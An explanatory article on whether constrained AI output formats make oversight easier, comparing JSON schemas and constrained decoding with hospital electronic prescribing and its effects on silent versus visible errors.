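# Do constrained output formats make AI oversight easier or create new failure modes?

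## Forms, free text and two kinds of error

A constrained output format is a fixed structure that an AI system's answer must follow, such as a set of named fields with permitted values. The alternative is free text, which is ordinary sentences with no required structure. Developers choose constrained formats mainly because software can read them. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) lists the usual uses as extracting data, filling databases and passing one AI agent's output to another. These uses all need the same item in the same place every time, which a program can check without understanding the content.

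When hospitals replaced handwritten drug orders with electronic forms, many errors went away, but staff began to make new ones, such as picking the wrong item from a drop-down list or failing to change a preset dose. Constrained AI formats may similarly reduce the errors that a checker can see while increasing those that look correct.

### One order, three ways

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with a sinus infection to take an antibiotic, "amoxicillin, five hundred, three times a day for a week". The written order is *Amoxicillin 500 mg TID x 7d*, where TID means three times a day, but the handwriting is so bad that the number could be 500 or 250. The pharmacist can't tell which, and phones the doctor. The call is a nuisance, but the patient gets the right dose.

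An AI system with a transcript of the same conversation might answer in free text:

> Start amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day for seven days, for sinusitis. The doctor did not say how the patient should take it. Capsules by mouth would be usual, but please confirm.

The same system, filling in a form, might return:

```
drug:           amoxicillin
dose_mg:        500
route:          oral
times_per_day:  3
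days:           7
reasons:        sinusitis
```

The form is quicker to read, and a pharmacy's computer can act on it directly. But only the free-text answer shows that the doctor never mentioned a route (the way a drug enters the body). In the form, "oral" looks exactly as it would if the doctor had said it. Here the guess is right and does no harm. If the form listed 250 mg instead of 500 mg, however, it would look just as tidy, and because 250 mg is also an ordinary dose of amoxicillin, nobody could tell from the form alone that the doctor had said something else.

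*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which six teams used language models to turn doctor-patient conversations into structured orders. Each order had a description, a type (medication, lab, imaging or follow-up), a reason, and the line numbers in the transcript where it originated. In one example, the doctor tells a patient to continue omeprazole, a drug for acid reflux. The correct output omits omeprazole because the task excludes existing prescriptions that the doctor does not explicitly renew. If a system included a correctly formatted omeprazole order, a reader could not tell from the order alone that it was wrong.

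### A schema in a few lines

A schema is the machine-readable description of a format: its fields, their types and which values are allowed. The large AI companies' services use versions of JSON Schema, a standard for describing data in JSON, which is a notation that programs use to exchange information. A schema for the invented order could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "drug":          {"type": "string"},
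    "dose_mg":       {"type": "number"},
    "route":         {"enum": ["oral", "intravenous", "intramuscular"],
                      "default": "oral"},
    "times_per_day": {"type": "integer"},
    "days":          {"type": "integer"},
    "reasons":       {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"},
                      "minItems": 1}
  },
  "required": ["drug", "dose_mg", "times_per_day", "days", "reasons"],
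  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word `enum` marks a field whose value must come from a closed list of options, like a drop-down list on a screen. If the patient takes medicines through a feeding tube, none of the three routes is right, and the list has no option for recording that.

Every answer must contain the fields listed under `required`. An order with no dose does not fit this schema, so software can reject it immediately. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* tells developers to mark every field as required. To let the model leave a field empty, a developer has to permit the special value `null`. This makes `null` an escape value, a permitted option meaning that no answer can be given. In a closed list, an entry such as "insufficient evidence" serves the same purpose.

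The `default` is a value that stands unless someone changes it. According to *Annotations*, part of JSON Schema's reference pages, a validator (a program that checks an output against stated rules) does not fill in a missing value with the default, but by convention a missing value means the same as the default. `route` is not among the required fields above, so an answer can omit it, and the program that receives the order will probably treat the omission as an instruction to use the oral route.

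Finally, `minItems: 1` requires `reasons` to hold at least one entry, even if the doctor gave no reason. This requirement is awkward because models did worst on the reason field in the competition that Corbeil and colleagues describe. The best score for reasons was 41.3 out of 100, measured by word overlap with the annotators' answers, while the best accuracy for order type was 81.5%. Corbeil and colleagues suspect that reasons are scattered through a conversation. The field was also optional, so annotators had filled it in less often.

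OpenAI's service accepts upper and lower limits on numbers in an output format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists such limits as unsupported, along with minimum list lengths above 1. A maximum dose could therefore be part of the format with OpenAI but need a separate check with Anthropic.

An output has schema validity if it fits its schema, whether or not its content is true. The order for 250 mg is valid. Developers can almost guarantee validity through constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format.

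### Four outcomes

The overseer is the person or program that decides whether the order goes through. It could be the pharmacist trying to read the handwriting or a ten-line script that rejects any order without a dose. Here, "oversight" means deciding whether to accept an output, though in AI safety the term often covers much more, including how a company trains a model and whether it releases one.

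Each output the overseer receives has one of four outcomes, a division that comes from Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, a study of small models that convert pizza orders into structured data. As shares of all outputs, the four add up to one:

$$A + S + U + R = 1$$

*A* is the share of correct answers. *S* is the share of silent errors, which are wrong answers that are well formed and plausible, so the recipient can't detect them from the output alone. *U* is the share of unreadable answers, such as broken JSON, an answer that stops halfway, or an order with no dose. *R* is the share of refusals, where the system declines a request it should have answered. Unreadable answers and refusals are visible errors, because the recipient can notice them from the output alone and try again or phone the doctor.

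A silent error can still be found, but not from the output alone. A pharmacist who went back to the transcript would see that 250 should be 500, but they would need a reason to open it. The line numbers in Corbeil and colleagues' format make the lookup quicker, although the best score for getting those numbers right was only 63.0 out of 100.

An escape value counts as a refusal if the conversation contained the answer, and as correct if it did not. A missing order counts as a silent error because the remaining list is still well formed. The winning team in the competition used GPT-4 with constrained decoding and scored 81.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both invented and omitted orders. Part of the shortfall from 100 may come from the answer key, since the human annotators did not fully agree with one another, and newer models would presumably do better. Still, a format alone does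 not prevent a model from leaving something out.

Someone also has to look in the right place to notice a visible error. OpenAI's service returns a refusal in a separate field. Anthropic's labels each response with the reason the model stopped, using one label for refusals and others for answers cut off by a length limit. But a refusal from Anthropic's service still arrives with status code 200, the web's ordinary code for success, so a program that checks only that code will treat the refusal as an answer.

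Because the shares sum to one, a change of format obeys a simple piece of bookkeeping:

$$\text{rise in silent errors} = \text{fall in visible errors} - \text{rise in correct answers}$$

If a format removes eighty visible failures and produces eighty more correct answers, the share of silent errors stays the same, but if it produces only thirty more correct answers, the other fifty failures have become silent errors. The invented figures below show how much two formats can differ over 1,000 orders.

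| Outcome | Free text | Format 1 | Format 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 850 | 930 | 880 |
| Silent error | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Unreadable | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Both formats abolish unreadable answers, and both raise accuracy. A developer who looked only at those two results would be pleased with either. But Format 2 nearly doubles the silent errors, and it leaves the overseer with 10 visible failures to investigate where free text gave 90. (These are net figures. Format 1 may also have turned some visible failures into silent ones while correcting a larger number of old silent errors, and only a comparison on the same inputs would show that.)

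The question about any format is whether it lowers the share of silent errors or turns visible failures into silent ones. Constrained formats almost certainly reduce unreadable answers. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced schema-valid answers between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time without constrained decoding and 100% of the time with it, though errors of meaning remained. OpenAI tells developers that its structured outputs "can still contain mistakes", and Google, in *Structured outputs*, advises them to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

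In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) calls the worrying case "wrong answer, valid schema". *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) cites Ray's recommendation to report schema validity, answer accuracy and the wrong-but-valid rate separately. The wrong-but-valid rate is roughly *S*, and reporting accuracy alone would hide it, as it does for Format 2.

### Why compare AI outputs with hospital order forms

Clinicians use computerized physician order entry (CPOE) software to enter drug and test orders through forms, and the software sends each order directly to whoever must act on it. *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, reports that most hospitals and outpatient practices use some version of CPOE.

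Computerized order entry in medicine closely resembles constrained AI output formats. Kaushal and Bates (2001), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, explain that even basic CPOE secures legible and complete orders by "only accepting typed orders in a standard and complete format", which amounts to requiring schema validity. Most systems also suggest default doses, routes and frequencies. A required field would stop one of the medication errors Kaushal and Bates give as examples, an amoxicillin order with no route.

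A pharmacist or technician has to read and understand a handwritten prescription before filling it, and can ask about an order that is illegible. Computerized provider order entry (CPOE) eliminates illegible handwriting, which also removes one occasion for asking. Hospitals have used CPOE for decades, and PSNet describes a growing recognition that it can create safety problems of its own, particularly where it is poorly designed. Nobody has a comparably long record for AI outputs.

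The comparison is no longer purely an analogy. Language models already draft structured orders from conversations, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) covers an automated AI program for prescription refills in Utah and the doctors who are wary of it.

The comparison with clinicians is limited, mainly by who fills in the form. A clinician enters their own decision and can notice if the finished order isn't what they meant. A model working from a transcript reports someone else's decision, so the overseer has to make that check. A clinician who finds no suitable option can also call someone or work around the software, while a model can use only the options the developer provided. OpenAI's guide warns that its models will always try to follow the schema, and may invent content when the input is unrelated to it. The guide recommends telling the model in advance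 what to return in that situation.

People and models also make different kinds of errors. People make mistakes through haste or misreading. A tired doctor might click on amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, because it sits next to amoxicillin in an alphabetical list. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and chooses among them, so its wrong values will often fit the surrounding text. A blood-pressure drug prescribed for sinusitis looks odd, but 250 mg of amoxicillin does not, even when that is the wrong dose. Hospital error rates therefore can't simply be applied to AI, and neither can remedies such as adding space between the lines of a menu. Knowledge of which features of a form lead to errors may still apply.

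A flaw in a schema is present in every call that uses the schema, and the same model will tend to respond to it in the same way each time. Hospital forms can also repeat a flaw. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the layout of the ordering screen for potassium chloride at first led to more potentially harmful orders. Kaushal and Bates note that the fault was easy to fix. But many different clinicians used that screen, and staff intercepted the harmful orders before they reached patients. An AI system may fill in the same faulty field thousands of times before a person reads one of the results. However, a developer who finds the flaw can correct it for every later call at once.

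## What happened when hospitals replaced handwritten orders with electronic forms

Most early research on computerized physician order entry (CPOE) counted the errors it prevented, and published reductions ran as high as 81%. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) examined the errors it encouraged. The study covered one ordering system at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between 2002 and 2004, using 32 interviews, five focus groups, observation of staff at work, and a survey of 261 interns and residents. It identified 22 ways in which the software made medication errors more likely.

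One of the 22 problems concerned doses. The system listed each drug in the unit sizes the pharmacy stocked, and doctors who rarely prescribed the drug mistook that size for a usual or minimum dose. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Koppel, 2005) reports that 73% to 82% of the surveyed doctors had misread the screen this way at least once in the previous three months, and that 10% to 14% did so daily. Stopping an old drug and ordering a new one were separate operations, so a patient could end up on both. Reminders to renew antibiotics were stickers on the paper chart, where a doctor at the computer would not see them. Of the doctors surveyed, 83% had seen at least one unintended gap in treatment. A single patient's drugs could fill 20 screens, some of which did not show the patient's name. The ordering screens were inflexible, so 92% of the doctors had trouble ordering nonstandard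 drugs.

Only some of the problems on this list apply to AI formats. Crashes, small fonts and computers that don't exchange data are faults of a particular installation. The stock units and inflexible screens are more relevant because in both cases the form itself led doctors towards a wrong order or had no good place for the right one.

*Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) collected objections that came within weeks. The vendor, Eclipsys, pointed out that the study examined a single site using a first-generation product that Eclipsys no longer sold. The software dated from the late 1960s, and the hospital had replaced it in 2004. David Bates, whose research had found large benefits from CPOE, objected that the researchers had not measured whether CPOE raised or lowered error rates. Koppel conceded that many newer systems lacked the problems on the list, but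 said that they had introduced new errors.

Bates's objection matters most here. A doctor who reports seeing a problem in the last three months may have seen it once or fifty times, and may have corrected it each time. Nobody asked doctors the same questions about paper orders. The survey is good evidence that these sources of error existed, but it doesn't show whether patients received more wrong orders than they had with paper.

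### Counting errors in two Sydney hospitals

In *The safety of electronic prescribing*, Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013) counted prescribing errors at two teaching hospitals in Sydney that had each recently installed a different commercial ordering system. Three pharmacists who did not work for the hospitals reviewed the medication charts of 629 admissions and found 1,164 errors, or 185 per 100 admissions.

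The reviewers classed 493 of these errors (42.4%) as system-related, meaning that the software's design had very probably contributed and that another cause, such as ignorance of the drug, was unlikely. They sometimes tried to re-create an error in the software to see how it could have happened. Typically, a doctor had ordered a drug that made no sense for the patient but was next to a sensible one in the menu. Wrong menu selections made up 43.4% of the system-related errors. Most of the others happened when doctors edited prewritten orders or missed steps that paper had never required, such as changing a preset time.

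The reviewers rated only 11 of these 493 errors as potentially serious. In one, a doctor meant to stop a patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, but instead cancelled a separate entry for the drug's target range. The warfarin order stayed active and the patient received a dose.

The same researchers had audited these wards when they still used paper, and had found 406 errors per 100 admissions. The published abstract gives the comparison as 220 errors prevented against 78 generated, which is easy to misread. The 220 is the net fall, from 406 to 185, after the new errors have already been subtracted. The software prevented about 299 of the older kinds of error per 100 admissions and added about 78 new ones:

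$$299 - 78 \approx 220$$

So the ratio of old errors removed to new errors created was nearly four to one, better than the abstract suggests.

What kinds of error went away matters as much as how many. Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, had split the errors on the same wards into two groups. Procedural errors are orders that are unclear, incomplete or in breach of the legal rules for prescriptions. Clinical errors are orders for the wrong drug, dose, route or time, along with problems such as duplicated treatment. Their counts work out as follows:

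| Errors per 100 admissions | Paper | Electronic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Procedural | 303 | 25 |
| Clinical | 102 | 139 |
| All | 406 | 164 |

(The total of 164 is lower than the 185 in the later paper. The gap is 135 errors, which is exactly the number of system-related timing errors in the later count. It's unclear whether the paper charts had a comparable check for timing, so the earlier figures are probably the safer ones for a before-and-after comparison.)

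Procedural errors, which are mostly visible, nearly vanished, but clinical errors, which are usually well formed, rose by about a third. This pattern is much like Format 2 in the invented table.

Clinical errors rose in all three wards that switched, though the rise was statistically significant in only the smallest ward. Over the same period, they fell from 214 to 169 per 100 admissions in three wards that stayed on paper. Without the system-related errors, the clinical error rate in the electronic wards would have dropped to 83 per 100 admissions. However, staff can notice clinical errors. In one case, a nurse noticed that a doctor had ordered a saline infusion into the space around the spine instead of a vein.

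Studies elsewhere also found fewer prescribing errors overall. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals* (Devin, Cleary and Cullinan, 2020) reviewed 35 studies that compared electronic ordering with paper. In the median study, the odds of a prescribing error with electronic ordering were about a quarter of those on paper, though the studies varied widely in results and quality. Errors caused by the technology appeared in 31 of them. Many of the 35 studies also counted procedural and clinical errors together. If the Sydney wards are typical, much of the median reduction comes from fewer incomplete and unclear orders, so it gives little idea of how the number of wrong doses changed.

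### A larger share is not a higher rate

A share can grow just because everything else has shrunk, so the 42.4% alone doesn't show that software made prescribing worse. A Swiss children's hospital provides an unusually clear example of this effect.

*Prescribing errors in children* (Satir, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the records of 500 patients from before the University Children's Hospital Zurich introduced CPOE and 500 from after. Errors fell from 78.4 to 25.1 per 100 prescriptions. Reviewers found 203 dose-selection errors in each period, but their share of all errors rose from 11.3% to 29.7%. Doctors wrote more prescriptions in the second period (2,723 against 2,299), so the rate of dose-selection errors fell slightly, from 8.8 to 7.5 per 100 prescriptions, a change small enough to be chance.

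Most of the errors that disappeared were missing or wrong information, such as an order that didn't say how to give the drug. The new system had no automatic dose check, and doctors already had a separate web tool for looking up doses, so there was little reason for dosing to improve. The comparison understates the effect of replacing paper, because only 38.9% of the earlier prescriptions were handwritten and the rest were already on partly structured electronic charts.

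The same arithmetic explains a finding that otherwise sounds alarming. Satir and colleagues report that the average severity of errors rose after the change. Yet potentially harmful errors fell from 18.4 to 10.5 per 100 prescriptions. The minor errors had fallen faster, which left a smaller but nastier remainder. (The severity ratings are shaky in any case, since the two reviewers barely agreed on them.)

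New software might also cause errors only until people get used to it. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) tested this by reviewing 35,322 orders from three periods at an Australian children's hospital. The study counted only errors that could cause at least moderate harm.

| Time since the switch | All errors per 100 orders | System-related errors per 100 orders | System-related share |
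|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First 70 days | 4.7 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 1 year | 3.4 | 0.9 | 26% |
| 4 years | 2.6 | 1.1 | 43% |

The rate of system-related errors dropped in the first year, then gradually rose again, and after four years it was not significantly different from the starting rate. Errors of other kinds more than halved, which mostly explains the 43% share. Raban and colleagues suggest two reasons why system-related errors persisted. New junior doctors arrive every year, and the people who maintain the software learn about its faults largely through user requests and incident reports, which don't show how common each fault is. When the researchers re-entered the faulty orders in the fifth year, the software had some feature that should have prevented about a third of them.

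### Were the new errors harder to catch?

In Sydney, ward staff had detected only 66 of the 493 system-related errors (13.4%) before the audit. This is the most quoted Sydney figure on silent errors, but staff may have been missing most errors of every kind, so it doesn't by itself show that the new errors were subtle.

Westbrook and colleagues' 2013 paper doesn't give a detection rate for the other 671 errors on the same wards, which would be the right comparison. The nearest substitute is in *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), for which Westbrook, Li and colleagues examined 3,291 patient records from the same two hospitals, covering both paper and electronic prescribing. Staff had detected 21.9% of the 539 errors that were likely to harm a patient.

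13.4% is lower than 21.9%, but the two groups of errors are quite different. Most of the system-related errors were minor, and a busy pharmacist has less reason to correct a minor error or record noticing it. Looking only at potentially serious system-related errors removes some of that difference. Staff caught 3 of those 11 errors (27%), but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 61%. It therefore remains unclear whether the new errors were harder to catch.

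All of these rates probably understate how often staff noticed errors. The reviewers sometimes checked a chart before the ward pharmacist had done that day's round, so staff had not yet had a fair chance to catch some errors. Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* adds that staff may have spotted some errors without recording them.

A bigger problem in the opposite direction is that the audit could not detect when a doctor picked the wrong drug from a menu if that drug was a believable choice for the patient, as Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge. These fully silent errors are missing from both the 493 and the 66. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, which compared two ways to look for errors, gives some reason to think this gap is real. In interviews, hospital staff mentioned wrong menu picks and orders on the wrong patient's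 record, but a review of records found neither.

*Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* reports interviews in which some hospital staff said nurses struggle to detect such errors because they have to work out the intended prescription from the recorded one. An overseer reading a model's completed form is in much the same position.

Detecting errors also depends on the people who check the orders, and CPOE changed their work. In *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system*, McLeod, Karampatakis and colleagues (2019) observed ward pharmacists in an English hospital before and after the switch. Screening the medicines of ten inpatients took 16 minutes longer, and the share of pharmacists' time spent with patients fell from 5% to 2%. The pharmacists said they could review a chart more thoroughly with test results and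 notes to hand, but thought the overall risk of medication errors had risen. That last view is an impression from six people interviewed during a difficult period, about seven weeks after the switch.

### The break-even point

Even without a proper comparison, the Sydney totals put a limit on how bad the trade could have been. If staff detected 13.4% of the 78 new errors per 100 admissions, about 67.5 went undetected. Let *c* be the share of the 299 prevented errors that staff would have caught anyway on paper. Undetected errors increased only if the number of prevented errors that would have slipped through was smaller than 67.5:

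$$299 \times (1 - c) < 67.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c > 1 - \frac{67.5}{299} \approx 0.77$$

In other words, the switch increased undetected errors only if staff had been catching more than about 77% of the errors that it removed. (Using the net figure of 220 by mistake would give 69%.)

Whether staff had already been catching the prevented errors on paper depends almost entirely on the procedural errors, which account for about 279 of the 299 per 100 admissions. If staff caught only 22% of all errors, as they did with harmful ones, about 233 of the prevented errors would have gone undetected on paper. The electronic forms introduced 67.5 new ones, so the switch would have been a clear improvement. New errors would cancel out that improvement only if the audit had missed another 166 per 100 admissions, more than twice as many as it found.

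Suppose staff caught 22% of the clinical errors and 95% of the procedural ones, since a nurse can hardly give a drug without knowing the dose. Then only about 30 of the errors that the electronic forms prevented would otherwise have gone undetected, and the switch would have more than doubled the number of undetected errors.

The first assumption is probably closer to the truth. Over half of the procedural errors on paper were breaches of legal or procedural rules. Many such orders can be understandable, and nurses may simply act on them even when the error is obvious. In *Medication errors*, Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005) studied a London intensive care unit where nurses gave drugs on electronic orders that lacked the required signature. Some of the undetected errors that CPOE removed were therefore technicalities, so a count of undetected errors can make the benefit to patients look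 larger than it was.

### Harm to patients

Counting only serious errors avoids some of this problem. Westbrook and colleagues found in 2012 that potentially serious errors fell by 44% in the Sydney wards that switched, from 25 to 14 per 100 admissions, with no significant change in the wards that stayed on paper. About two thirds of the fall came from procedural errors. Reviewers had rated 81 of the procedural errors on paper as serious, so visible errors were not always harmless. Serious clinical errors fell from 17 to 13 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. There was no sign that they had increased, even though clinical errors as a whole had.

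The results from the London unit were less reassuring. Shulman and colleagues compared nine days of handwritten prescribing with 17 days of electronic prescribing, using software that did not check doses or warn about drug interactions. The share of prescriptions with an error fell from 6.7% to 4.8%, but outcomes were no better among the errors that reached patients. The three most dangerous errors in the study all involved electronic prescriptions. In one, a doctor ordered diamorphine, a strong opioid, at 7 mg per kilogram of body weight instead of the intended 7 mg in total, which would have been a 70-fold overdose.

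Staff intercepted all three orders. A validator that checked only for a number and a unit would accept an order that extreme, but an experienced nurse or pharmacist can see that it is absurd. Three cases are too few to show that software made dangerous errors more common, particularly because the electronic sample contained more than twice as many prescriptions.

The available evidence suggests that replacing paper with electronic forms was worth doing. Total errors fell a great deal, and potentially harmful ones fell in both Sydney and Zurich. Most of the reduction was in incomplete or unclear orders, while wrong doses and other clinical errors fell little or rose.

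The most important measure would be deaths, but the literature on them conflicts. Westbrook and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Han and colleagues that reported an unexpected rise in mortality after the introduction of a commercial CPOE system. Satir and colleagues, citing later research, write that the overall evidence suggests electronic prescribing reduces mortality. Both could be right about different hospitals, because installing CPOE changes far more than the format of an order. In Koppel's survey, 84% of the doctors said that system crashes had delayed their medication orders. In the London unit, a patient's seizures lasted longer because a doctor had not correctly completed the step that activated a drug order, so the nurse never received it. Delays like these can kill someone even if every field on the form is correct, so a change in a hospital's death rate is weak evidence about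 the format.

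## How software enforces a format, and what that does to the answer

A developer can request a format in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce the format with constrained decoding. Developers who enforce a format normally request it in the prompt too, so a comparison between free text and enforced JSON measures the effects of both changes at once. Much of the disagreement over whether formats make models less accurate comes from confusing the two effects.

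### One token at a time

*Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025) describes constrained decoding as a loop around the model's usual process of giving tokens probabilities and picking one:

1. Software works out where the answer so far stands in the grammar, which is the set of rules that the schema implies.
2. It marks every token that could legally come next.
3. The model scores all the tokens as usual.
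4. The software sets the probability of each illegal token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the answer and starts again, until it picks the token that ends the answer.

In the amoxicillin form, a number has to follow `dose_mg`. At that point the software blocks letters and quotation marks, so the model cannot write "five hundred" in words. As a formula, the probability of the next token becomes

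$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is legal}]}{\sum_{v \text{ legal}} p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the model's own probability. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a legal token and 0 for an illegal one. The software doesn't change the model. The model's input for the next step includes the chosen token but no record of what the software blocked.

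Suppose a form has a field for a patient's risk of an allergic reaction, and the conversation barely mentions allergies. The schema allows "low", "medium" and "high", and for simplicity we assume each value is a single token.

| Value | Model's probability | After blocking "unknown" |
|---|---:|---:|
| unknown | 0.70 | 0 |
| medium | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| low | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| high | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The legal values had a total probability of 0.30, so the software divides each of them by 0.30. "Medium" goes from an outside guess to the clear favourite. If the software always picks the most probable token, which is a common setting, the form will say "medium" every time. It will look the same as a form for a patient whose risk really is medium, and the model's doubt has disappeared from view. (The blocked 0.70 could serve as a warning sign if somebody recorded it.)

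The decoding software works correctly here and preserves the relative odds of the three legal values, 20 to 6 to 4. The field receives an invented value because the list has no escape value.

### A legal start with a bad ending

Most values are longer than one token, and then the blocking can distort the odds between legal answers too. Ideally, the software would take the model's probabilities for complete answers, discard those that break the format, and rescale the rest:

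$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ is valid}]}$$

where $x$ is now a whole answer. Constrained decoding only approximates this. At each step it checks whether a legal ending still exists, and ignores how probable that ending is.

Suppose the doctor mentioned both amoxicillin and doxycycline, another antibiotic, and the transcript leaves some doubt about the final choice. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to starting the drug name with "amox" and 0.1 to "doxycycline". The form's list of drugs omits amoxicillin by mistake but includes amoxapine, an antidepressant, so the software allows "amox". For the next token, the model gives 0.99 to "icillin" and 0.01 to "apine". The software blocks "icillin", which raises the probability of "apine" to 1. As a result, the form orders an antidepressant for a sinus infection in 90% of cases.

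The ideal distribution would do so far less often:

$$p^*(\text{amoxapine}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 0.08$$

Even the ideal isn't reassuring, because it orders doxycycline 92% of the time when the model gave that drug a probability of only 0.1. This happens because the answer with most of the probability isn't on the list. The token-by-token method turns a wrong but sensible antibiotic order into a bizarre one.

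The same thing can happen without any mistake in the list. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that accepts 00000 or any five-digit string of zeros and ones that begins with 1, which makes 17 legal strings. A model that assigns every string equal probability should write 00000 one time in 17. With token-by-token blocking, it writes 00000 half the time, because half of its answers start with 0 and 00000 is the only legal string that does. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* gives a hypothetical case closer to ordinary forms, in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a number field that doesn't allow commas. With the comma blocked, it might write 890000 instead, which is valid but ten times too large.

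To get the ideal distribution, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that an answer continuing from it will be valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance "expected future grammaticality". Nobody can compute it exactly for most real formats, because it depends on every possible continuation. The simplest exact alternative is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and throws away invalid answers. In the drug example, it would need about nine attempts for each valid order.

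Özgü and colleagues developed a faster correction by training a small add-on to estimate the missing chance from information the decoding software already has. Averaged over their test formats, it brought the output four to five times closer to the ideal, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long as plain blocking. An earlier correction method took up to 20 times as long. Their tests used formal logic expressions and database queries, so the benefit for ordinary forms is unknown. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a class of decoders built for speed in production systems draws from the token-by-token distribution rather than the ideal one.

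### When enforcement cannot lower accuracy

After these examples, it may be surprising that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement never makes the right answer less probable, under two conditions. Let $y$ be the right answer, with $T$ tokens, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of all legal tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. Blocking divides the probability of each token by $Z_t$, so

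$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \cdots \times Z_T} \geq p(y)$$

because no $Z_t$ can exceed 1. If the model gives any probability to illegal tokens along the way, the right answer becomes strictly more probable.

One condition is that the format must allow the right answer. Both invented examples break it because their forms have no place for "unknown" or amoxicillin. The other condition is that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without enforcement. A format that leaves no room for reasoning will usually break this second condition.

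The proof also concerns only the right answer. Blocking illegal answers raises the probability of wrong legal answers too. Suppose a one-token answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, a 0.2 chance of being wrong but legal (a silent error), and a 0.3 chance of being illegal. After blocking, the chance of a right answer rises to 0.71 and the chance of a silent error rises to 0.29. Many developers would accept that trade, but an overseer who relied on illegal answers as a signal of trouble can no longer do so.

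### What enforcement repairs

The clearest benefits come from tasks where the model has the right content but writes it in the wrong form. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Akash Chavan gave small models 14 tasks, such as copying the details of a business card or a receipt into JSON. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, for example "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With the schema enforced, they had to write numbers, and they wrote the correct ones. Their score on that task rose from 0 to 1.

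Enforcement also supplied missing fields. The content score of the one-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.77 to 0.99 with the better of two enforcement programs. (With 14 tasks, a single task is worth 7 points, so the exact figures don't mean much.)

Enforcement could not repair a misunderstood task. One request called for a web search followed by an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, produced only the search, with or without enforcement, and the schema accepted this because it required just one action. The Llama model produced both actions under one of the enforcement programs and got full marks, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Like a validator, the scoring checked that each action had its required fields but not what the fields contained.

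Larger models also put wrong values in correctly formatted answers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all converted to text first. On the ordinary text, GPT-5.4 produced schema-valid JSON more than 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values matched the answer key, and 48.6% of its answers matched it completely. The best model on that material got 83.0% of values right. In one case, a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35".

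These figures overstate the number of real errors because the scoring required an exact match. "United States" got no credit where the key had "American", and a correct list lost marks if its order differed. About half of GPT-5.4's answers were valid but differed from the key somewhere, which sets a rough upper limit on its silent errors.

Singh and colleagues got their main results by putting the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. When they enforced it for three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracts entries from auction catalogues, also reports a small gain for most models and a small loss for one. The gain was much larger for compressed models run on local hardware, because they produced no valid JSON without enforcement. Enforcement seems to do little harm, and sometimes helps a lot, when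 the model only has to copy the answer from the document.

### From broken answers to wrong ones

*The Constraint Tax* reports a much worse outcome. Ray gave three models, with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, 1,000 short problems each. They included two-step arithmetic, keeping track of who holds a key after several swaps, and simple logic. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON. In another, software enforced a schema whose only content was the answer. Sorted into the outcomes used earlier, Ray's results are:

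| Outcome | JSON on request | JSON enforced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct and valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Silent error (wrong but valid) | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Unreadable | 38.5% | 0.0% |

Schema validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell by 1 point. Silent errors, which are well-formed but wrong answers, therefore rose by about 39 points, in effect replacing all the unreadable answers. A dashboard that tracked only validity would have shown 100%, even though 89% of the answers were wrong.

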